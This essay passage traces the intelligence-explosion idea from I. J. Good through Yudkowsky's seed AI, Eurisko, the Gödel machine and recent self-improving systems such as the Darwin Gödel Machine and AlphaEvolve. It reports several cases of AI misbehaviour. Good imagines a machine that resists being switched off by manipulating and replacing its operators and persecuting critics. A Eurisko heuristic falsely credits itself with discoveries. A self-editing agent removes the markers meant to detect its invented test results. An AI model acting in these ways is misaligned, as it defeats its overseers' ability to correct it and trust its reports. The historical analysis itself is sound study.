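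The example of Turing supports less than Chalmers needed. It may show that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they design. But the thesis is about designers who produce better designers, and the computers of the 1940s were not better designers than Turing. We also can't easily call the difference between Turing and an average person small without a scale to measure it on. Chalmers himself noted that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the argument depends on choosing a scale that matches what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. The point about speed is better, but it is a separate argument about hardware.

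Chalmers claimed only a "prima facie case" for the thesis, one that stands until somebody answers it. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he responded to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

### Good's own doubts

Good had considered some of these difficulties, mostly in 1962. He accepted that people might have to settle for machines that are "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs an immense memory but only a little intelligence. Such machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. In that case, specially bred men and women would be the main hope for an explosion. Good thought it "odds on" that machines have no such limit, and added that any limit might last only until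 the specially bred geniuses attacked the problem.

In a note to the same chapter, Good suggested that a brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might have "insuperable problems of organisation" and be "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can be too large. This would explain why genius is close to madness and why people are not much more intelligent than they are. But he preferred to explain the first by the ill-treatment that geniuses and madmen have often suffered in their youth, and the second by physical limits. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make people top-heavy.

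If the second explanation is right, a machine could have a much larger brain than ours. But Good wanted his educated computer to design a larger machine, and if the first explanation is right, each enlargement would make the machine harder to organise, so his series of machines would have diminishing returns. He also passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments with small artificial networks might be very misleading about large ones.

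Good also wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers took the problem more seriously. He thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be that people or machines didn't want one, and that machines might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in their interests.

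An editor of the 1962 book objected, in brackets at the end of the chapter, that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had worked for decades without decisive progress. The example was poorly chosen, but it illustrates the point, because a field may be stuck for lack of data or because it has nothing to discover, and a cleverer researcher can't change either.

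### No hours and no secret project

Good said little about time compared with the writings of the 2000s. He mentioned no hours or days in any of the three passages. The shortest period in them is a month, in the 1962 passage, and it is the interval between great advances in fields such as medicine, not the time a machine takes to redesign itself. His argument doesn't fix a time either, since 49 generations could take 49 years or seven weeks, depending on whether each takes a year or a day. Chalmers, trying to be cautious, took "soon" to mean within decades, though he thought years would not be unreasonable and noted that some people would say days.

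Later summaries of Good's argument put more emphasis on speed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute write that Good expected machines smart enough "to make themselves smarter", which would keep improving and "quickly" leave human intelligence far behind. Good's 1965 paragraph doesn't include the word "quickly", and it describes machines designing other machines rather than changing themselves. Good did mention self-improvement in 1962, but as the remedy for selfishness.

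Good did not imagine a small group working in secret, either. He expected the machine to be very expensive, because the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, although he thought the speed of electronic parts might bring the cost down. He also discussed the problems of a world that had lived with such machines for some years. The machines would have to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they had caused by eliminating disease and designing efficient robots.

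Good wanted there to be only one machine in the end, but he expected this to come about through merger and international agreement rather than through someone winning a race by a few days, as in FOOM. He argued that machines can exchange information much faster than the members of a human committee can talk, so several of them could act as one, and how many there were would be "a matter of definition". Sooner or later, he thought, there should be a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations, since otherwise the machines might come into conflict.

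### Taking science fiction seriously

People who quote Good's famous 1965 paragraph often leave out its ending. Chalmers and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both stop at "the last invention that man need ever make". Barrat complained that writers omit the condition that the machine must be docile. He restored it, but called it the end of the paragraph's last sentence. Two more sentences follow, which the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* includes. In them, Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". He knew this might sound fanciful, but it seemed "very real and urgent" to him.

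Good acknowledged that science-fiction writers had the idea before him, but he did not name a story in the paragraph. Chalmers later suggested Campbell's "The Last Evolution" as perhaps the most notable forerunner, though this is not evidence that Good had read it.

In a 1996 interview that Barrat reports, Good also said that looking into neural networks had moved him to write the paper. He was speaking more than thirty years later, but the dates support his account, since his first passage about an explosion appears in a report on perceptrons. (Barrat says IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron in 1960, which must be slightly late, because the report is from June 1959.) He may well have got the idea from both sources. Either way, his premises about design and intelligence don't depend on a story, and anyone can check them.

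According to History of Information, the director Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computing and artificial intelligence for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film does not depict an intelligence explosion, since its dangerous computer, HAL, never designs a better version of itself.

In 1962, Good wrote that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines need not come into conflict. They would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government" and ended the paragraph with "Oracles of the world unite!" Good offered the idea half as a joke, and as good news. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, published four years later, a similar merger leads to humans losing control of the planet. The similarity doesn't show that Jones took the plot from Good, because anyone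 who imagined two giant computers during the Cold War would probably have put them in America and Russia.

### From survival to extinction

Good had recognized the danger by 1959, when he mentioned extermination. In a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, he explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It might recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and see that they were well paid. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary. Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of the machines, "just as we should with politicians". Yet he had opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine.

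In 1998, at the age of 82, Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote a biography in the third person at the organisers' request, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat found it years later among papers that Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, had given him. In it Good recalled the first sentence of his paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He believed that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote of himself. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle the rivalry between countries by joining together.

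## Seed AI: a program designed to rewrite itself

The ultraintelligent machine that Good described in 1965 is already better than everybody at every intellectual task before it designs anything. Yudkowsky proposed starting with a program less intelligent than a person, which would improve itself until it was more intelligent than anyone. He was using the name "seed AI" by September 1998, when he posted a half-finished guide to building one, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998). One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", using Vinge's word for a mind far above the human level. A new version followed in May 2000. Yudkowsky wrote "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" in his announcement of version 2.0a (2000).

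His shortest definition comes from a November 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*. The program repeatedly rewrites both its code and its architecture (how its parts fit together) until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is clever enough to create rapid infrastructure.

### One turn of the loop

Yudkowsky gave more detail in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he revised during 2000. He listed four abilities that an AI needs in any subject. To apply them to its own code, the program must represent the code in data structures that mirror it, notice simple facts (for instance, that two routines do the same job), understand what each piece is for, and invent a design that meets a given goal. It then installs the new version and begins again.

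How far a program can improve itself depends on what each new version is better at. Suppose a program spends half its time searching its memory, and it finds a search method that is twice as fast. It can now do every job in three quarters of the time, including looking for further improvements. But if it only looks for the same kinds of improvement as before, it will run out of them sooner. To get much further, it also has to become better at finding new kinds of improvement.

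Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. Late in his plan, a program would be able to understand and optimise all its own code. He expected this to produce a "superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but not a wholly new design. That would take a "fundamental spark of creativity", which he wasn't sure the program would have. He also imagined AIs all over the world sharing improvements through a common pool, and wondered whether they would collect all the easy ones in the first two days, "after which nothing interesting will happen". So even in his most optimistic period, he did not think that access to its own code would be enough for a program to set off an intelligence explosion. How far self-improvement goes depends on how much each improvement helps the program make further ones.

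In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes software that merely changes itself, as some viruses do to escape detection, from software that tunes itself to its task. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for software that could repeatedly replace its own methods with quite different ones.

### What a program could do that a brain cannot

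People can learn mathematics, but they can't perceive their own brains learning it or alter them to learn faster. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky remarked that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus encoding the memory. A program could read all of its own source code and, as a last resort, inspect its machine code in the computer's memory.

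*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* lists reasons why AIs might pass the human level quickly, including the ability to add computing power and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. Software is also easier to copy than a brain, so a program could try a risky change on a duplicate and discard it if the change failed.

The most original item on the list was a sense for code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works pixel by pixel, because people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex" for perceiving programs. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) he said he meant the analogy exactly. A codic cortex would perceive code, picking out small features before larger ones, much as the eye picks out edges before objects. It would not write code or have any purposes. One way to build it would be to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones,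 which would give the AI a blurred picture of what the line does. The AI would see the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory, while a person reads it line by line and loses track of how the parts correspond.

A later forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, points out that code is a fairly simple environment compared with what people handle by sight and hearing. That makes a sense for code easier to build, but it may also mean that perception isn't what holds programmers back. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* opens with a story about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines every day until he learned about loops. A loop is an instruction to repeat other instructions, so he had presumably been writing out every repetition by hand. Learning this one idea helped him more than his speed did. The advantages on Yudkowsky's list would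 help a program carry out and test ideas, but they give less reason to think that it would have good ones.

In 1999, Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI, its "ancestral savannah", and thought that AI should first be put to work as an unobtrusive programming tool that finds bugs and saves developers' time. He was right on this point, which was far from obvious then, and programming became one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI took over on a large scale. But language models learned it from enormous amounts of code written by people, without a specially designed codic cortex.

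### Jumps and bottlenecks

The first detailed forecast of a seed AI's progress was a reply to the philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately become superintelligent. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. While trying to answer it, he began listing the properties of a seed AI and realised that they needed a separate page, which became *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

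His answer used three quantities. Power is raw computing capacity, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power, and intelligence results from the two. The loop arises because a more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. He expected the program to get stuck for a while trying to understand its own architecture, and then to go "all the way" once it succeeded.

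Two cases show how much a seed AI's progress depends on the efficiency of its original code. In the first, human programmers write clumsy code, and the AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain to be barely conscious. If it then learns to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old intelligence takes up only one per cent of the machine, and it can use the other 99 per cent to become cleverer. In the second, the programmers write such efficient code that the AI reaches human ability with a tenth of a brain's power. It has no spare capacity and may be no better at optimising code than the people who made it. It could remain at the human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, though Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten years.

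He concluded that a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards" was more likely than steady progress, and that the snap would begin below the human level and pass it rapidly. The model doesn't really support so definite a conclusion, because nobody had measured any of the three quantities, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that a suitable level of power might put a bottleneck almost anywhere. It does support the weaker point that a machine need not stop exactly where people did. More could have replied that all people have roughly the same intelligence, which might indicate a universal barrier. Yudkowsky anticipated this too. Evolution produced the brain, and the brain does not redesign itself, so the place where evolution stopped is little evidence of where a self-improving program would stop.

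In *The Plan to Singularity* he added that Cro-Magnons, meaning us, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so he expected programming ability to jump at about the human level. The comparison is mostly a joke, since Neanderthals never had computers. Cro-Magnons also went without them for tens of thousands of years, and people learned to program only after many generations had built up the mathematics and engineering it required.

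By August 2001 he had a more cautious outline. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, listed steps towards the design in his paper "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the successor to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The early ones are humble. The AI must form the idea of "three billiard balls", then of "three", then of "number", and somewhere along the way it learns to play noughts and crosses. The whole project has three stages:

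1. The programmers work towards general intelligence, while the program modifies itself without intelligence, by simple rules that improve other rules.
2. The program uses its general intelligence to understand its own design, and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. The program's skills, above all in design, rise to human levels, through teaching or more hardware, until the Singularity.

He defined a hard takeoff here as beginning when the AI is improving without significant further human help and not stopping until it is well past human intelligence. The definition doesn't specify how long this takes. He stressed that a hard takeoff need not begin as soon as the AI starts to modify its own code. He guessed that it would begin after the AI had a human style of thinking but well before it was a human being's equal, because a program has so many other advantages.

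### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky meant to build a seed AI. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had started, he answered in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999) that designing was "all well and good" but that he first had to make sure there was an Internet able to run it and a community of programmers able to code it. The result was *The Plan to Singularity*, in which volunteers would develop a new programming language, Flare, and an AI framework called Aicore, both with freely available source code. Companies would adopt them because they made software cheaper. A central project would build the seed AI only at the end, using everything the industry had learned, and then perhaps rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars.

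He chose this roundabout route because he thought a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. But in a note added after the institute's founding in July 2000, he wrote that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, that the institute did not plan to make the source code public, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, as set out in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. No experiment had shown that a small team could do the work. The idea of a small group in a basement therefore replaced an earlier plan for a large industry with many contributors, which looks rather more like what happened later.

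Yudkowsky's forecast date also changed. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, preferably 2005. This was a deadline rather than the most likely date, since Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would destroy the world first. In January 2001 another list member recalled that Yudkowsky's date had once been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. Yudkowsky replied in *What's in store for 2008?* (2001) that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date.

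He made the change mainly because he had worked out "how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He argued that neurons work at only about 200 cycles a second, so the brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do jobs that a fast chip could do one step at a time.

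In *Re: AI:This is how we do it* (February 2002), he guessed that building a seed AI was likely to be 80 per cent building general intelligence, 10 per cent making it self-improving and 10 per cent making it "Friendly", his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. On these figures, self-improvement was a small addition to a problem that nobody had solved. If four fifths of the work comes before self-improvement, predicting the date of the takeoff mainly means predicting ordinary progress in AI.

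A critical essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, treats the dates as a failed prediction and quotes the institute's own guess of "probably around 2008 or 2010". The essay admits that it deliberately collects poor predictions, and Yudkowsky has disowned his work from those years, but the essay's explanation of the error is helpful. The view at the time was that AI would improve because somebody wrote better code, and that modest hardware would be enough. Over the past decade, AI has improved largely through training, with huge amounts of computing power and data. This counts against the cluster of cheap computers. It also matters for self-improvement, because most of the ability is no longer in the program that a seed AI was supposed to read.

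### From the program to its goals

Yudkowsky defined seed AI in a 1999 message replying to someone who had scoffed at talk of it as a "nemesis of humanity". He wrote that he certainly wasn't worried about that. By the summer of 2001, he was writing that the programmers should be "FINISHED" with Friendly AI before a hard takeoff starts. He wanted the essential structure in place even earlier, by the time the program wrote its own machine code or showed real creativity in modelling itself.

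This urgency comes from the program's ability to rewrite itself. Programmers can correct an ordinary program whenever it does something wrong, but a seed AI changes its own design, perhaps faster than they can follow, and its later versions may be able to prevent corrections. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* therefore rules out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. The AI's goals have to survive every rewrite. A program that understands its goals has a reason to preserve them, whether they are good or bad, because a version with other goals would pursue something else.

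What the goals should be soon became a separate subject. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed roughly that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky joked that the text should not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

The institute gradually stopped trying to build a seed AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* notes that in about 2005 Yudkowsky was still describing the few brilliant programmers he would need to build one. Much later, an editor of LessWrong's page on the term marked it as needing an update because it "still talks about SingInst trying to build a Seed AI". By then the institute was working on the mathematics of goals and self-trust and had left others to build AI.

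### Eurisko

*The Plan to Singularity* named Eurisko as the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any ...". The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko from the late 1970s. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It arrived at ideas like prime numbers, but after a while its discoveries dried up. Lenat thought this was because AM could form new concepts but not new heuristics, so the old heuristics suited the new concepts less and less.

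In Eurisko he stored the heuristics in the same format as the concepts, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical rating called its "worth". The program could take a rule apart, change or generalise a piece of it, try out the result and raise or lower its rating. This is a real self-redesign loop, because the program also tried to improve the rules it used to make discoveries.

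Eurisko's great success was in a war game, the 1981 Traveller tournament, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of spaceships under a thick book of rules. Lenat let Eurisko fight simulated battles overnight, then went through the results in the mornings and weeded out bad ideas. Most human players brought a balanced fleet of large ships. Eurisko designed a swarm of slow, heavily armed small ones, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. One of its tricks was to destroy its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The organisers then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournament if he won a third time, and he withdrew. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and the program 40 per cent.

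Eurisko also produced a new kind of failure. One of its heuristics quickly rose to nearly the highest possible worth, and Lenat at first could not see why. He found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Another heuristic rated the rules the program had written as poor, marked them for deletion, and happened to delete itself among the first. To prevent such failures, Lenat kept a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it.

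Eurisko never achieved runaway self-improvement. It did well in fields where Lenat had supplied a good way to represent the subject, but its progress slowed once it had used up the possibilities there. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's success in a similar way. AM made its discoveries by changing small pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change often produced a meaningful mathematical idea. In most other subjects, a random change to code produces nonsense. Lenat decided that machines first needed a large store of common knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people typed that knowledge in by hand.

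Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, he conceded that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps "mildly exaggerated", but he thought other researchers had wrongly dismissed Eurisko as a failed theory when they could have reused its parts. He guessed that they didn't reuse them because the source code was closed and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. That may explain why nobody else continued the work, but not why the program slowed down or why Lenat, who had the code and every reason to go on, gave up on the approach.

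### The Gödel machine

In 2003, a few years after Yudkowsky's definition, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published an exact mathematical description of a self-rewriting program. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. LessWrong's page on seed AI describes it as a rigorous specification for a seed AI.

The machine has a part that does its ordinary work and a part that searches systematically for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, what it knows of its surroundings, and its goal. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life, the value of being in state s at time t is the total reward it can expect from then on:

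u(s) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The state includes the program. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the old program and go on searching).

The right-hand side accounts for any better rewrites the machine might find later. If the axioms are true, a proof means that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine can't accept a small improvement that blocks a large one. Eurisko's parasitic heuristic would also fail this test, as long as the axioms describe the reward correctly, because adding a name to a list earns no reward.

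The Gödel machine makes no change to itself until it has proved that the change will help. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must pass up some changes that would help. A more serious problem is practical. Programmers hardly ever prove that a change will make a large program more useful in an uncertain world; they try the change and measure the result. The Gödel machine has remained a design, valuable mainly because it shows what a guarantee of improvement would require.

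In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related obstacle for any program that requires proof before it changes itself. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of the kind such a program would use cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The program therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same system, even if the successor is just as reliable. Engineers can avoid this problem by relying on tests, but tests don't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

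### Programs that rewrite themselves today

The best-known recent attempt, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but doesn't require proofs. It starts from a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program, the scaffold, that lets the model open files, edit them and run tests. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, looks at records of tasks the agent failed, and has it edit its own scaffold. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

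After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On a second test, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible and ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also did a comparison run in which the original agent did all the editing, so that its descendants' gains could not help with later rounds, and the results were worse. This is direct evidence for the step the seed AI idea depends on, since agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents.

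However, the language model, which supplied most of the ability, stayed the same throughout, and people chose the tests. The run on the first test took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Lenat's old problem also came back when the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from inventing results for tests it had never run. One version removed the markers they used to detect the invented results.

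In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and a new group of colleagues also made the procedure that proposes the changes editable. The system added features such as a memory of earlier attempts, which also helped in new subjects, but it did not alter the language model it ran on. A wiki article, *Recursive self-improvement*, now similarly describes a "seed improver" as initial code that human engineers write around a strong language model.

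AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly improves other programs. A user supplies a piece of code and an automatic way to score it (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google's Gemini language models propose changes, the scorer tests them, and the next proposals build on the best versions. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for that case, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

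AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. It made a key operation 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. But AlphaEvolve could benefit from this gain only through the next Gemini, which people had to train. Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

A few systems do change the model itself by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and contain its abilities. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, train on them and then answer questions without the passage. It got 33.5 per cent right when it trained on the passage alone. After it had learned through trial and error which notes work, training on its own notes raised that to 47 per cent. But as it studied more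 passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

| System | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its heuristics and concepts | A protected core, and the way Lenat represented each subject |
| Gödel machine (on paper) | Any part of its program | Its hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold around a language model | The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents |
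| AlphaEvolve | Code that users give it, some of it used to train its successor's model | Its own model during a run, and the scoring |
| Self-adapting model | Its weights, through notes it writes | The training method and the way of scoring |

A seed AI would rewrite everything that makes it capable, but none of the working systems in the table does this. An early version of LessWrong's page predicted part of the reason, saying that neural networks "may have a much harder time" improving themselves than a program built for the purpose. A language model can print out its own weights but cannot read them as a programmer reads code, so it largely lacks the first advantage on Yudkowsky's list. Today's models improve the code around them, or help produce the data, chips and training methods for the next model.

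That second route could still bring large advances. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that "pieces of the loop are beginning to fall into place", as the most advanced models began to automate research and make original discoveries. This is closer to the "prosaic" loop that Jack Clark of Anthropic described, in which a whole laboratory's work speeds up, than to a program that edits itself.

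Unlike Heinlein's Mike and Clarke's telephone network, which wake by accident, Yudkowsky's seed AI improves itself because its makers designed it to, and they hope to observe the process. He said that it needs self-awareness, but explained that he meant only a working model of itself, like the one a person needs of a machine they want to repair, and not conscious experience. The most similar story is Campbell's "The Last Evolution", in which the machines build a better brain on purpose.

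## Does self-improvement speed up or run down?

Eurisko could rewrite its own rules, but it stalled after some good results. The argument over whether a better program would also stall, or would improve faster and faster, began with a calculation that Yudkowsky published as a teenager.

### Four years to infinity

"Staring into the Singularity" (1996) starts from the observation that computers double in speed about every two years while people do the research. Suppose that computers with human ability take over that research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the same amount of thinking takes them only one year by the calendar, and the next doubling takes six months. The intervals add up like this:

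2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four years, however many terms are added, so in theory the computers become infinitely fast within that time. Yudkowsky called this "a fairly pessimistic projection" because it assumed the machines would become faster but not smarter.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of thinking. If each requires one and a half times as much as the last, the total is eight years. If each requires twice as much, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and doublings continue every two years indefinitely. If each requires three times as much, the intervals lengthen to three years, then four and a half, and self-improvement keeps slowing.

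Hanson criticized the passage on 18 September 1998, in a message reprinted in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), though he called it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. He wasn't sure whether the doubling time was supposed to depend on the thinking power of all humanity or only on the part that goes into hardware research. He thought neither version fitted the record. World population had tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not shortened to match. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

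Hanson asked whether anyone on the list had figures for the number of researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published some in 2020, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated that doubling the density of a chip now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports Hanson, because the doubling time had stayed about the same despite the much larger workforce. But the increase was spread over some twenty doublings, so each one needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If we include this increase in Yudkowsky's sum, and treat doubling researchers' thinking speed as equivalent to doubling their number, the total rises from four years to a little under five. Rising difficulty alone therefore doesn't defeat the argument. A bigger gap in it is that chip research involves more than thinking. Engineers also have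 to build factories and wait for test results, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait.

Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that the loop already existed. Engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted they could manage without that help. He expected machines to take over more of this work, then asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

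Yudkowsky had a good answer ten years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He thought that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years ahead would barely change the chip industry's doubling time, perhaps to nineteen or seventeen months instead of eighteen, because their computers were not what limited them. On this view the industry's loop was real but very weak, and we can learn little from its steady growth about a loop in which the computers are the engineers. It also means that nobody had an example of a strong loop to study.

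His 1998 answer to Hanson was more of a retreat. He wrote that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He found it implausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities, and because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence. Its purpose was to show that the human record is no longer a guide once machines affect the speed of progress. He still expected a Singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI of this kind, but gave no new calculation.

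The day before, Hanson had looked for common ground by asking Yudkowsky which growth processes he would accept as comparisons. His list included the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and the progress of AI research. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied in the thread *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He also rejected analogies that favoured his own side, and instead listed the assumptions that arguments for a Singularity usually need. One was that intelligence above a certain level can rapidly improve itself or design a successor, which is very nearly the conclusion. He acknowledged that his theory had "advanced enough to disprove, but not to prove".

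### The pile in the racket court

In his November 2008 posts for the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished several ways progress can suddenly speed up. In a cascade, one development makes others possible. A cycle is a cascade that leads back to its starting point, so it can repeat. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for problems about motion. These are all common in history, but recursion, in which a system works on the process that produces its own improvements, is much rarer.

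Yudkowsky argued that the world had hardly seen any strong recursion. Natural selection produced brains, which did not redesign natural selection. Brains went on to produce science, but scientists still have much the same brains as the hunters of fifty thousand years ago. The growth that economists measure has come from minds that barely changed while their knowledge and equipment increased. Yudkowsky went back to the origin of life to find an event as large as the arrival of a self-improving AI. In the posts that he and Hanson reprinted, he describes a universe in which one star's success had no effect on the design of the next. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, and some of the errors copied themselves better. All those molecules together weighed far less than a mountain, but their copying was the only process that amounted to a search.

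He concluded that when a mind starts to improve itself, the process should either peter out quickly or explode. Gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole".

His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in a racket court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the details. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Adding bricks raises this average, which physicists call the multiplication factor, because a neutron then meets more uranium on its way out.

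Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team put in neutron-absorbing rods before adding layer 57. On 2 December 1942 they pulled the last rod out in steps. At each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Before the final twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, which amounts to fourteen doublings, or a rise of more than 16,000 times. The multiplication factor was 1.0006.

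The reaction in the pile grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them, the multiplication factor was only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought it to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken about a second and a half. Someone adding bricks and watching the meter, with no theory of what was happening inside, would have had no warning of this.

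Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend this as an argument by analogy, and it would be a poor one. The pile shows that a tiny change in a hidden number can turn a process that settles into one that runs away, but we can't infer from it that AI has such a number or that the number is anywhere near the threshold. Above its threshold, the pile's reaction also doubled at a constant pace, as the world economy roughly does, whereas the distinctive claim of FOOM is that the doublings come faster and faster. The late neutrons are more useful, because they show that two processes with the same returns can run at very different speeds, depending on how long each return takes to arrive.

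### Growth modes and a tool company

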